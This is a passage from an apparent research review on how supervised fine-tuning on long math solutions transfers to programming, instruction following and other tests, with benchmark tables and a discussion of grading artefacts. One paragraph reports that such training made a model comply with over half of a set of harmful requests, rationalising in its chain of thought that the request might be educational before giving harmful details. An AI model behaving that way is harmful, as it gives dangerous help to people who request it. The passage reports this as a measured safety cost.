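| 320 | 4 | 61.3 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 13,400 |
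| 640 | 8 | 66.0 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 12,600 |

Ren and colleagues call this pattern "dip and recovery". The programming score fell by more than half within a quarter of a pass through the training data, returned to its starting level by half a pass and kept rising, but the IFEval score took about four passes to recover. A researcher who stopped after one pass would have concluded that math training helps programming only a little and makes a model worse at following instructions.

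The early drop may come more from unfinished answers than from lost programming skill. The base model wrote about 800 tokens per programming problem, and after 20 updates it wrote almost 15,000. On one geometry problem, the model after 40 updates kept returning to an equation it could not solve and reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without giving an answer. After 640 updates, it solved the problem in two ways, compared the results and corrected an arithmetic error. The size of the drop also depends on how quickly the learning rate rises at the start of training. In a run with a slower rise, the LiveCodeBench score never fell below 35.9%.

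The team also trained a model for a single pass through the training data, to reproduce the weak transfer that Huan and colleagues had reported. The model's score on MATH500 rose to 90.5%, but its score on LiveCodeBench rose only to 42.2% and its score on IFEval fell to 54.3%. With a learning rate one-fifth as high, the LiveCodeBench score fell to 34.4%.

This reproduces the earlier result only in part. Huan and colleagues' model lost 8 points on LiveCodeBench after processing about 70,000 solutions, more than three times as many as in this single pass, so short training cannot be the whole explanation. The two teams also got different scores for the same model before fine-tuning (29.7% and 37.5% on LiveCodeBench, 60.4% and 77.8% on MATH500), so their testing procedures must have differed.

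### Long solutions, short solutions and an arithmetic game

To find out which features of the data matter, Ren and colleagues trained the same base models on four datasets of about 20,000 examples each, with the same schedule. The first is the set of long solutions. The second has the same questions and answers but leaves out the thinking, keeping only the short step-by-step explanation at the end. The third, NuminaMath, pairs the same questions with solutions written by people, which are usually short and sometimes skip steps. The fourth contains only long solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game.

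| Training data | Qwen3-14B: AIME 2024 | Qwen3-14B: LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-8B: LiveCodeBench | InternLM2.5-20B: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 29.1 | 17.6 |
| Long, checked solutions | 66.0 | 55.1 | 31.0 | 26.0 |
| The same without the thinking | 17.0 | 40.3 | 31.8 | 17.9 |
| NuminaMath | 14.0 | 20.4 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Countdown | 41.7 | 43.8 | 32.8 | 22.1 |

Removing the thinking eliminated most of Qwen3-14B's gain in both math and programming. Training on NuminaMath did not improve the AIME score and cut the programming score almost in half. A team that used only NuminaMath would have found strong evidence that math training harms programming.

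The researchers attribute the damage to the poor quality of NuminaMath's solutions. That is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate quality, because the short solutions from Qwen3-32B also differ from NuminaMath's in that a language model wrote them. After training on NuminaMath, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of about 560 tokens per MATH500 problem but almost 14,000 per programming problem, up from 1,500 before training. It probably often failed to stop, so the fall in programming performance does not necessarily mean that the models forgot how to program.

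In Countdown, the player combines three or four given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. If the numbers are 4, 6 and 25 and the target is 94, a player might try (25 + 6) × 4, see that 124 is too large, go back, and try 25 × 4 − 6 = 94. A long solution contains many failed attempts, checks and fresh starts, but no geometry, algebra or Python.

Even so, the game raised Qwen3-14B's AIME score by 27 points and its LiveCodeBench score by 6. It raised the AIME score far more than training on short solutions to real math problems did. The game cannot have taught the model the mathematics or programming these tests require, so the gains must come from eliciting what the model had learned in pretraining. According to Ren and colleagues, the model carried over the habit of trying something, checking it, and going back if it fails.

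Longer answers could account for some of the effect. After training on Countdown, Qwen3-14B wrote about seven times as many tokens per programming problem as before, and the experiment had no comparison dataset that encouraged long answers without useful checking. The team counted phrases such as "verify" and "test case" in the answers of the model trained on long math solutions. At the end of training, correct programming answers contained 6.7 of these phrases per 1,000 tokens, and incorrect answers contained 4.0. However, a model can write such phrases without doing any real checking. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy first rises and then falls as chains of thought get longer, and that the best length is shorter for more capable models.

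### Which base models benefit

The table shows what eight passes through the long math solutions did for base models of different sizes.

| Base model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Tokens per LiveCodeBench answer, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.7 → 5.0 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 28,900 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.0 → 30.7 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 22,200 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0 → 47.7 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 17,200 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.7 → 66.0 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 12,500 |
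| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 → 25.0 | 15.7 → 24.3 | 20,900 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0 → 51.0 | 17.6 → 45.1 | 16,600 |

The smallest Qwen3 model did not improve in either math or code. On one number theory problem it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. It had learned the wording of a check but not how to carry one out. When the researchers compared the trained 1.7B and 14B models on 11 long training solutions, the larger model's advantage was greatest on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark a conclusion or a change of approach.

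Qwen3-8B's AIME score quadrupled, but its programming score rose by only 2 points, which could be chance. When it was trained instead on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the same number of math problems, it reached 42.1% on LiveCodeBench, a gain of 13 points, although it did somewhat worse on AIME. The choice of teacher made little difference for Qwen3-14B. So there is no fixed size below which transfer fails, and transfer in smaller models may depend more on the source of the solutions used in training.

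Model size also doesn't reliably predict the gain across families. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B rose from 7.8% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench, while Google's Gemma3-27B, more than three times as large, rose from 4.7% to 21.5%. Both gains should be interpreted with some caution. Gemma's MATH500 score also rose from 26.3% before training to 89.1% afterwards, and a jump that large probably includes learning to present answers in the required form.

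Training on code also improved math scores. The team trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 programming problems with long solutions written by another Alibaba model, QwQ-32B. Its LiveCodeBench score rose to 66.9% and its AIME score to 60.3%. Programming data raised the AIME score almost nine-tenths as much as math data did, while math data raised the LiveCodeBench score six-tenths as much as programming data did.

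### Repetition, overtraining and a cost in safety

Training for eight passes instead of one updates the model more times and also shows it each solution repeatedly. Ren and colleagues separated these two effects by fixing the number of updates at 640.

| Examples | Passes | Examples per update | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
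| about 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 63.4 |
| 20,480 | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 59.8 |

The runs in the bottom two rows processed the same number of solutions, but training on 2,500 solutions eight times gave much better results in both programming and math than training on 20,000 once. Repeated training on the small dataset was enough for a 14-point gain on LiveCodeBench. Other teams have used only about a thousand solutions, though they evaluated the results mainly on math.

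Repeating the training data eventually does harm, but only under harsh settings. When the team doubled training to sixteen passes and let the learning rate decline as usual, LiveCodeBench ended at 58.0%. With twice the learning rate, held constant, it peaked at 51.3% and then fell to 30.9%. AIME fell from 56.7% to 37.0% over the same period, so the model was also getting worse at math, the skill it was training on.

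Training on long solutions also made models more willing to help with harmful requests. GPT-4.1 judged that Qwen3-14B-Base fully complied with 20.0% of the 300 harmful requests in HEx-PHI before this training, 23.3% after training on the short solutions, and 53.7% after training on the long ones. The model often began with a warning, then wrote in its chain of thought that the request might serve an educational purpose, and then gave the harmful details. Since both training sets contain the same math, the long chains appear to be responsible. The researchers suspect that training a model to work around obstacles also teaches it to work around reasons to refuse.

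### Matching supervised data to reinforcement learning

These results leave it unclear whether RL still has an advantage. Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with RL on the same questions, for the same number of updates, and it reached only 19.7% on AIME and 44.0% on LiveCodeBench. But this was a weak baseline, since Huan and colleagues had reached 55.7% on AIME with RL from the same base model. Ren's team also warns that the outcome depends on the design of the reward.

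Hou and colleagues made a more careful comparison, although none of their twelve tests of transfer involves programming. The tests cover science, planning, common sense and similar subjects. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on about 17,000 math problems, with eight attempts at each, and its average score on the twelve tests rose from 33.8 to 43.8. An SFT dataset with one correct solution per problem contains far less material than those eight attempts, so the researchers built SFT sets of increasing size:

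- about 15,000 solutions, one for nearly every problem
- about 39,000, equal to the number of correct attempts during RL
- about 138,000, equal to all attempts, of which some 98,000 have a wrong final answer

They also varied which model wrote the solutions, using either Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B itself. The table gives the average over the twelve tests.

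| Source of solutions | About 15,000 | About 138,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |
| *RL, for comparison* | 43.8 | 43.8 |

Training on the 39,000 correct solutions closed most of the gap between SFT and RL, and training on the full 138,000 closed the rest. The best mixture took 30% of its solutions from Qwen3-14B in the small set and 10% in the large one. Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can transfer better than RL, but SFT's 0.6-point lead is about as large as its statistical uncertainty. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

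Surprisingly, wrong solutions did not hurt performance. Replacing about 10,000 of them with new correct ones left the average almost unchanged, at 43.4. When Qwen3-32B graded 10,000 wrong solutions from each source, it rated the intermediate steps wholly or mostly correct in 91% of cases.

SFT caught up with RL here only when it trained on solutions from a model that had already gone through RL. Training on solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B, which a developer could collect without RL, gained only 3 points over the base model at full scale. This agrees with the digit experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, in which SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL.

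The averages also exaggerate how badly the small SFT sets did. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10%, yet the model trained on 15,000 solutions from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. It must often have given answers that the grading program could not read. MMLU-Pro and an extended version of it account for about three-quarters of the gap between RL and the small set of solutions from the RL-trained model. On the other ten tests, 15,000 well-chosen solutions came close to RL, which averaged 44.7. The small set from the RL-trained model averaged 43.2, and the best small mixture averaged 44.5.

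### Repeated solutions or different ones

The two teams seem to disagree about repetition. Hou and colleagues held the amount of training roughly constant and reduced the number of different solutions, for instance by giving the model one solution per problem eight times instead of eight solutions once each. Transfer got worse as variety fell, and they conclude that the number of unique solutions matters more than the amount of computation.

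The results may be compatible, because the teams repeated different things. In the eight-pass example, the model saw every question eight times in both conditions, and only the solutions varied. Ren's team compared 2,500 questions seen eight times with 20,000 questions seen once. Repeating a question may help, and giving a new solution each time may help more, but neither team tested this combination. The experiments also differed in base model, learning rate and solution length.

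### Rare methods and a simplified theory

Hou and colleagues think that more solutions to the same problems improve transfer because larger sets include more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each solution and arrived at a list of 138, including parity arguments, the pigeonhole principle and unit conversion. The set from the RL-trained model covered 101 of these methods with one solution per problem and 132 with eight. The attempts made during RL covered 137.

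To test whether the range of methods in the training data matters, the researchers trained a model on solutions that used only the more common methods. On MMLU-Pro, this model used rare methods 455 times, and 40 of those uses led to a correct answer. A model trained on the ordinary set used them 550 times, and 108 led to a correct answer. The training data therefore influenced which methods the model tried. But MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so 108 correct answers are less than 1% of the test, and rare methods can explain only a small part of a difference of 20 or 40 points.

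The team supports the idea with a theorem about a very simple network. Each question contains K cues, and each cue points to a different correct answer. Each answer stands for a method. The network already stores the link between every cue and its answer, as if from pretraining, and training adjusts only how much it attends to each cue. In the SFT data, one answer to each question is common and the others are rare.

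After one training step, both SFT and RL have an error of at most log(K)/K on questions like those in training. Each new test question contains only one of the cues, so only one method works. RL's error on these questions shrinks in proportion to 1/K³, whichever method is needed. SFT does equally well on methods that make up at least 1/log(K) of the training answers, but its success rate is at most one half on methods that make up 1/K or less. For K = 1,000, those thresholds are about 14% and 0.1%, and the theorem does not cover the range between them.

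SFT leaves the network with little attention for the rare cues because common answers produce large updates and rare ones produce small updates. RL rewards every correct answer equally. The theorem assumes that RL optimises the exact average reward, so the simplified RL doesn't have to discover rare methods by trial and error, whereas real RL does. The theorem also assumes that the network starts with all the necessary knowledge, so it describes how training elicits methods, not how a model acquires them.

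### Theorems in place of worked solutions

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, changed the form of the training data instead of its length or amount. They extracted about 6,400 rules from the worked solutions in MATH's training set. The entry for each rule states when it applies, gives counterexamples, and explains how its parts correspond to the objects in a problem. Other entries chain several rules together. The table compares training on these entries with ordinary SFT on the worked solutions. GSM1K is the private counterpart of GSM8K.

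| Model | GSM1K: before | GSM1K: worked solutions | GSM1K: theorems | MATH500: before | MATH500: worked solutions | MATH500: theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.3 | 39.0 | 57.2 | 30.6 | 23.4 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 64.2 | 76.1 | 40.4 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.9 | 26.7 | 41.4 | 40.6 | 44.4 | 55.0 |

Training on worked solutions to competition problems lowered all three models' scores on grade-school arithmetic by 10 to 17 points, so transfer failed even within mathematics. Training on the theorem data caused no such loss and raised MATH500 scores in every model.

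Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary SFT teaches a model to associate keywords with solution steps. In one test, they asked models whether the Pythagorean theorem applies to a triangle and varied one of its angles. Mentioning "right angle" made models more likely to answer yes, even when the angle was not 90 degrees.

The comparison does not prove that stating the conditions explicitly helped, because the theorem entries also differ from the worked solutions in wording and structure. All three models had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and training on MATH's terse solutions may have stopped them from writing out each step. Correct answers also do not always show that a model used correct rules. In one solution that the researchers present as a success, the theorem-trained model expands (2x − 10)³ with the term 400x instead of 600x and still finds the right roots. The researchers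 tested only mathematics, including geometry problems with diagrams, so the effect on programming is unknown.

### Whether the earlier results still stand

Supervised training on math can improve programming. After such training, Qwen3-14B-Base gained an average of 17 points on LiveCodeBench over three runs, and several other base models also improved. However, the direct evidence comes from a single team, since neither Hou and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues tested programming.

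Most of the earlier failures occurred under different conditions from those in which transfer worked. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained LLaMA 13B, a much weaker base model than Qwen3-14B, on short solutions written by people. The NuminaMath result suggests that such data would still fail even with a strong base model and eight passes. The drop that Huan and colleagues measured is harder to explain this way, because they used the same base model and long, checked solutions.

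The new results do not show that a developer can train a finished general-purpose model on math without making it forget other skills. Ren's team trained base models, which had less to lose than the instruction-tuned models that Shenfeld and colleagues started from. Qwen3-14B-Base improved to 68.9% on IFEval, but Alibaba's general-purpose version of the same model scored 90.5% with thinking off when Huan and colleagues tested it.

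Even with these gains, the math-trained model is well behind Alibaba's version in programming. It scored 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, while Alibaba's version scored 81.0% with thinking on, though the two scores are not exactly comparable because the testing differed.

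## Experiments with about a thousand worked solutions

In early 2025 two teams fine-tuned the same model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on a thousand or fewer worked solutions. Before fine-tuning, the model solved about a fifth of the problems on AIME 2024, and afterward it solved half or more. DeepSeek had used 800,000 examples to bring a model of the same size to 72.6%. Both teams concluded that the model had already learned the necessary mathematical skills in pretraining and that the examples got it to apply them.

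### How the teams chose their examples

For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of math problems and discarded those that a small math model solved within four attempts. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then tried each remaining problem 32 times. They kept the 2,125 problems that this model solved only one to three times, and had three strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, write solutions.

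The team scored each solution with a formula that gave 30% of the weight to length, 20% to words such as "check" and "verify", 25% to tentative words such as "perhaps", and 25% to connectives such as "therefore". They took the best solution to each problem and kept the 800 with the highest scores. They then trained the model on these solutions 15 times over, or about 190 updates. The first version of the paper used a slightly different set of 817.

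For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly on mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a solution to each. They removed badly formatted items and questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could answer, which left 24,496. They then repeatedly picked a field at random, such as geometry, and chose a question from it, favoring those with long solutions. The final 1,000 questions cover 50 fields. Training on them took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

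These experiments used few examples but depended on a lot of earlier training. The models that wrote the solutions came from much larger training efforts, and the model that filtered LIMO's problems had been trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

### The gains, and the control of thinking length

Ye and colleagues report that the AIME 2024 score rose from 16.5% to 63.3% and the MATH500 score from 79.4% to 95.6%. Their first version reached 57.1% and 94.8%. Muennighoff and colleagues report that the AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% and the MATH500 score from 84.0% to 92.6%.

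The s1 and LIMO teams started from the same model, but the AIME scores they measured for it differed by 10 points. Each of the exam's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, and the s1 team gave the model only one attempt at each. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) averaged eight attempts per problem and measured 14.6% for the starting model, 35.8% for s1 and 53.8% for the first LIMO model. LIMO's gain on AIME is therefore well supported, while s1's is smaller than its developers reported. LIMO's gain on MATH500 is less certain, because Huan and colleagues measured a rise of only 6.4 points, from 80.0% to 86.4%.

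Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the AIME result. The first model scored 44.6% on AIME 2025, according to the team's software repository (GAIR-NLP, *LIMO*, 2025), and that exam took place after the team had collected its data.

The s1 team also controlled how long the model thought, with a method they call budget forcing. The model normally ends its chain of thought with a special marker and then answers. The program can insert the marker early to shorten the chain, or block it and add the word "Wait" to lengthen the chain. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After the program added "Wait", the model reread the question and counted three.

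Budget forcing raised s1's AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, but this is weak evidence of a gain because the difference is two problems. The benefit levelled off after about six extensions, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often sent the model into loops. Any gain from budget forcing must come from eliciting abilities the model already had, because the method doesn't change the model's weights.

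### How much the selection mattered

Muennighoff and colleagues also trained the same model on other selections from their pool of 59,000 examples. Training on a random 1,000 gave an AIME score of 36.7%, and training on 1,000 chosen only for variety gave 26.7%, the same as the model scored without the training. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, about the same as the original selection of 1,000, but took 56 times as much computing.

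Ye and colleagues also found that the choice of training solutions mattered more than their number. Training on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions lowered the AIME score to 6.5%, and training on OpenThoughts, a set of 114,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to math, code and science problems, raised it only to 50.2%. They tested the effect of problem difficulty separately, using sets of 500 DeepSeek-R1 solutions. Training on past AIME problems gave a score of 51.5%, about 16 points higher than training on easy problems from MATH.

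Sun and colleagues disagree about selection. When they tested OpenThinker, a released model trained from the same starting point on the 114,000 OpenThoughts examples, it scored 64.2%, 10 points above the first LIMO model. They also compared training on three sets of 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Problems chosen for similarity to the AIME questions gave 56.0%, a varied random selection gave 55.7%, and the least similar problems gave 49.6%.

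The model that writes the solutions may matter more than the choice of questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes s1.1, a model trained on s1's questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini. In Sun and colleagues' tests, s1.1 scored 56.3%, 20 points higher than s1. Gemini's solutions may have been worse, leaving more room for good question selection to help.

More data also kept helping. The table shows Sun and colleagues' results for varied sets of DeepSeek-R1 solutions.

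| Training solutions | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.6 |
| 100 | 8.3 |
| 200 | 31.3 |
| 500 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 55.7 |
| 2,000 | 59.6 |
| 5,000 | 62.9 |
| 10,000 | 66.7 |
| 20,000 | 63.8 |

The drop at 100 solutions may come from too little training rather than too few examples. Every run made five passes, so the smallest set listed produced only about 16 updates. Ren and colleagues saw scores dip at a similar point, when a model had begun to write long chains but could not yet finish them. Ye and colleagues, who made 15 passes, reached 57.5% with 400 solutions, rising to 69.6% with 2,000.

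### Evidence that the model already had the knowledge

According to Ye and colleagues, such large gains require that the model learned the relevant knowledge in pretraining and that the training solutions show, step by step, how to apply it to hard problems.

To test the first condition, they trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same examples. It has the same size and architecture as the newer model, but its pretraining data were worse, especially in mathematics and code. It scored 65.2% on MATH500 but only 9.2% on AIME, less than the newer model scored before training on the examples. This is good evidence that the examples cannot replace pretraining, although Alibaba had also fine-tuned the two models differently beforehand.

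For the second condition, the team took 500 problems with several correct solutions each and used their scoring formula to sort the solutions into five levels. Models trained on higher-scoring solutions did better on both AIME and MATH500. But length makes up nearly a third of the score, so the experiment does not show how much the checking and exploring contributed.

Sun and colleagues provide different evidence for elicitation. They trained seven models, each on 1,000 solutions from a single field, such as algebra, number theory or calculus. All seven scored between 51.0% and 58.6% on AIME, including the one trained on calculus, which the exam does not require. A thousand calculus solutions cannot have taught the model number theory or geometry. The seven datasets shared DeepSeek-R1's way of working through a problem, with long exploration and frequent checks.

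The solutions do not need to be correct. A language model graded only 53.6% of the solutions in s1's training set as correct. Muennighoff and colleagues knowingly left the wrong ones in because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning. Yu and colleagues attribute a more extreme result to a 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues, in which just ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning. Yu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which disrupting the structure of the solutions did more damage than corrupting their content.

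Ten faulty examples can hardly teach a model mathematics, so this result is strong evidence of elicitation. Some gains from a thousand good solutions may still have a different cause. Yu and colleagues list other studies in which supervised fine-tuning increased the number of problems a model could solve given many attempts, or let it solve more complex problems by combining simple skills.

### What many attempts can and cannot show

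In an older experiment, Li, Wang and colleagues (*Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, 2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on 7,500 problems in the style of each test, then sampled 256 answers per question to look for ability that a single answer might not show.

| Test | One attempt, 7,500 examples | At least one of 256 attempts, 7,500 examples | One attempt, largest training set |
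|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.5 | 97.7 | 82.6 (960,000 examples) |
| MATH | 7.9 | 72.0 | 40.6 (480,000 examples) |

The larger training sets consisted of new problems and solutions written by GPT-4 Turbo. As the data grew, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts changed little, while single attempts succeeded much more often. Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that the model could already solve the problems and that more data made it do so reliably.

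They also estimated how often a single step is correct from the success rate on whole problems, assuming that errors are independent. On GSM8K, the estimated accuracy per step rose from 78.9% with 7,500 examples to 94.2% with 960,000, which would raise the chance of solving a five-step problem from 31% to 74%. A model can therefore improve greatly on whole problems without learning any new kind of step.

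The 256-attempt figures are suggestive, but they don't prove that the ability was there. The grading program checked only final answers, and lucky guesses add up over many attempts. With a chance p of hitting the right answer each time, the chance of at least one hit in 256 attempts is

1 − (1 − p)²⁵⁶

Suppose a model can only narrow the answer to a GSM8K question to 50 plausible numbers, and then guesses. It has a 2% chance of being right on each attempt and a 99.4% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Even a 0.5% chance per attempt gives 72%, the same as the MATH result. Some of the correct answers in the experiments surely came from sound solutions, but we can't tell from the totals how many. Guessing is less of a problem in programming tests, where an answer has to pass several unit tests.

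A second weakness is that the measurements come from models already trained on 7,500 examples rather than from the base model. The team defended this by citing earlier claims that fine-tuning adds no capability, but that is the point in dispute.

Guessing matters much less on AIME problems, which have 1,000 possible answers, because eight blind guesses would succeed less than 1% of the time. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 10 of the 30 problems at least once in eight attempts before training on the examples, and s1 solved 19. Training on the examples therefore let the model solve problems it had rarely or never solved before.

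This looks like acquisition, but it could still be elicitation if the model would have solved the same problems before fine-tuning, given hundreds of attempts. When Muennighoff and colleagues gave the original model up to 64 attempts per problem and took the most common answer, it still scored below s1. Plausibly, the model already had the mathematical knowledge but seldom produced long, self-correcting solutions until it was trained on a thousand examples of them. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined.

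### The AIME problems that remained unsolved

Sun and colleagues sorted the 30 problems of AIME 2024 into four difficulty levels by how often various models solved them. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts at each level.

| Model | Training solutions | Easy (4 problems) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
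| s1 | 1,000 | 96.9 | 58.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 31.3 | 0.0 |
| LIMO, first version | 817 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| OpenThinker2 | about 1 million | 100.0 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 |

Training on about a thousand solutions by DeepSeek-R1 was nearly enough for a model to solve the medium problems. On the hard problems, the score rose slowly as the amount of data increased and levelled off near 65%.

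Many of the failures on hard problems came from a single unreliable step. One problem is to find the distance from a point inside a tetrahedron to its faces, which requires the tetrahedron's volume. When Sun and colleagues posed the steps as separate questions, s1.1 found the volume in two of eight attempts and got the other two steps right every time. It also solved the full problem in two of eight attempts. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with large-scale RL, got every step and the full problem right all eight times.

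The models' usual methods failed on the extremely hard problems. In one problem, each corner of an octagon is colored red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that was red. The simplest approach is to consider each possible number of blue corners in turn. DeepSeek-R1, whose solutions most of these models had learned from, kept trying a more complicated method that adds and subtracts overlapping cases. It could count the arrangements with exactly four blue corners when asked only about those, but on the full problem it often answered too quickly and got it wrong.

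The zeros in the last column partly result from how Sun and colleagues chose that group, which consists of problems that the models they tested almost always failed. But the models they trained themselves, on 100 to 20,000 solutions, also hardly ever solved these four problems. The limit probably comes from this base model and its training solutions rather than from SFT in general. Cai and colleagues' 2026 models, which had newer pretraining and far more fine-tuning data, scored up to 87.6% on that year's AIME.

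### Why small models gain less from long solutions

Model size also matters. After training on LIMO's 800 examples, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights scored 2.5% on AIME 2024, and one with 72 billion scored 68.3%.

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared long and short solutions to MATH's 7,500 training problems. An Alibaba model that reasons at length wrote the long ones, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the short ones. The table gives average scores on five math tests, including GSM8K and AIME 2024.

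| Qwen2.5 model | After long solutions | After short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Models with up to 3 billion weights learned more from short solutions, and larger ones learned more from long solutions. Meta's Llama models showed the same pattern, with the switch occurring between 3 and 8 billion weights. The smallest Qwen model also learned more from a weaker teacher, averaging 20.4 with a 3-billion-weight teacher and 16.9 with a 72-billion-weight one. The 3-billion-weight model scored 45.9 after training on a mixture of one part long solutions to four parts short ones, higher than with either kind alone.

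Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small models know too little mathematics to follow the long solutions. As evidence, they found that a mathematics-specialised version of the 1.5-billion-weight model had a much smaller disadvantage with long solutions than the general version. Training most changed the probabilities of words like "wait" and "but". The smallest model that Ren and colleagues trained also learned the wording of checks without learning how to check.

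Training for longer might also have narrowed the gap, since the models made only two passes through the data. Even a smaller model can do better. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-weight model scored far higher on AIME 2024 than the 3-billion-weight model trained on LIMO, though it started from a math-specialised model and had a thousand times as many examples.

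## Checks on the tests themselves: answer format, leaked questions and chance

Some of the largest gains and losses in these experiments involve scores that are worse than random guessing. A score depends on the wording of the prompt, the program that reads the answers, how much the model was trained on similar questions, and chance. Any of these can make fine-tuning look more helpful or more harmful than it was.

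### Scores below chance

The table shows some of Hou and colleagues' results from training Qwen2.5-7B on math and testing it on other subjects. The SFT column gives the results of fine-tuning on the small set of solutions written by Qwen3-14B.

| Test | Before training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 9.2 | 45.7 | 1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro+ | 21.0 | 31.8 | 0.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 10.9 | 42.9 | 42.1 |
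| ACPBench | 23.3 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| ARC | 42.1 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| HEAD-QA | 33.6 | 33.6 | 31.4 |
| PIQA | 77.1 | 76.1 | 77.5 |

The starting score on MMLU-Pro is no better than guessing, so it is almost useless as a measure of the model's knowledge. The same model solved 88.6% of GSM8K and very likely had some knowledge of at least one of MMLU-Pro's subjects. The jump to 45.7% after RL is therefore probably not all transfer from math.

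Scores barely changed on ARC and PIQA. In its standard configuration, the testing software scores these tests by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to each option, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. For MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, the model has to write an answer, and a program searches the text for it. This difference also suggests that training changed how the model wrote its answers more than what it knew.

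Leaving out BIG-Bench Hard and the two MMLU-Pro tests cuts RL's average gain from 10.0 points to 4.5, and two-thirds of what remains comes from ACPBench. The pattern of scores suggests that answer format explains the difference, but this was not measured. Some of the gain on the three excluded tests may well be real.

Apparent forgetting may also come from how a test is graded. HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up content, has two possible answers, so guessing should score about 50%. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the base model and all three math-trained versions scored lower, with one SFT model at 2.3%. The grading program probably could not read most of that model's answers. If 97.7% of them had been readable but wrong, reversing the model's answers would have made it an excellent detector of made-up content.

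ACPBench, which largely determined the Transferability Index, may exaggerate transfer in the same experiment. Qwen3-14B-Base initially scored less than half what Hou and colleagues measured for the older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B, though the two teams may have used different parts of the test. The index may therefore mostly reflect a change in answer format.

These doubts apply to some results more than others. A model cannot pass LiveCodeBench by guessing a letter, so something else, such as unfinished answers, must explain the drop in programming scores after SFT. A model that no longer answers in a usable form is also less useful, even if it has lost no knowledge.

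### The same answers, scored by different programs

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the effect of format by using several grading programs to score the same answers, generated by released models before and after RL. Asked for a runner's average speed, Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." Its RL-trained version put the letter B inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around text. Both answers were right, but a program that reads only boxed answers marked the base model wrong.

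The table shows how much RL appeared to improve this model on 500 science questions from ARC's harder section.

| Where the program searches for the answer | Gain from RL (points) |
|---|---|
| The last box only | +30.6 |
| A box, or an explicit statement in the text (Lyu's own program) | +9.8 |
| A box, then any answer letter in the text | +1.0 |
| A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Lyu then pooled results from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC for four pairs of 7-billion-weight models, three from the Qwen family and one from Mistral. The average gain was 22.5 points with grading programs copied from public code, but 4.0 with Lyu's program. By this measure, 82% of the reported gain was a change in format. A separate check, in which language models read the full answers, put the share at 77%. The share was still 79% when the prompt included an instruction to box the answer.

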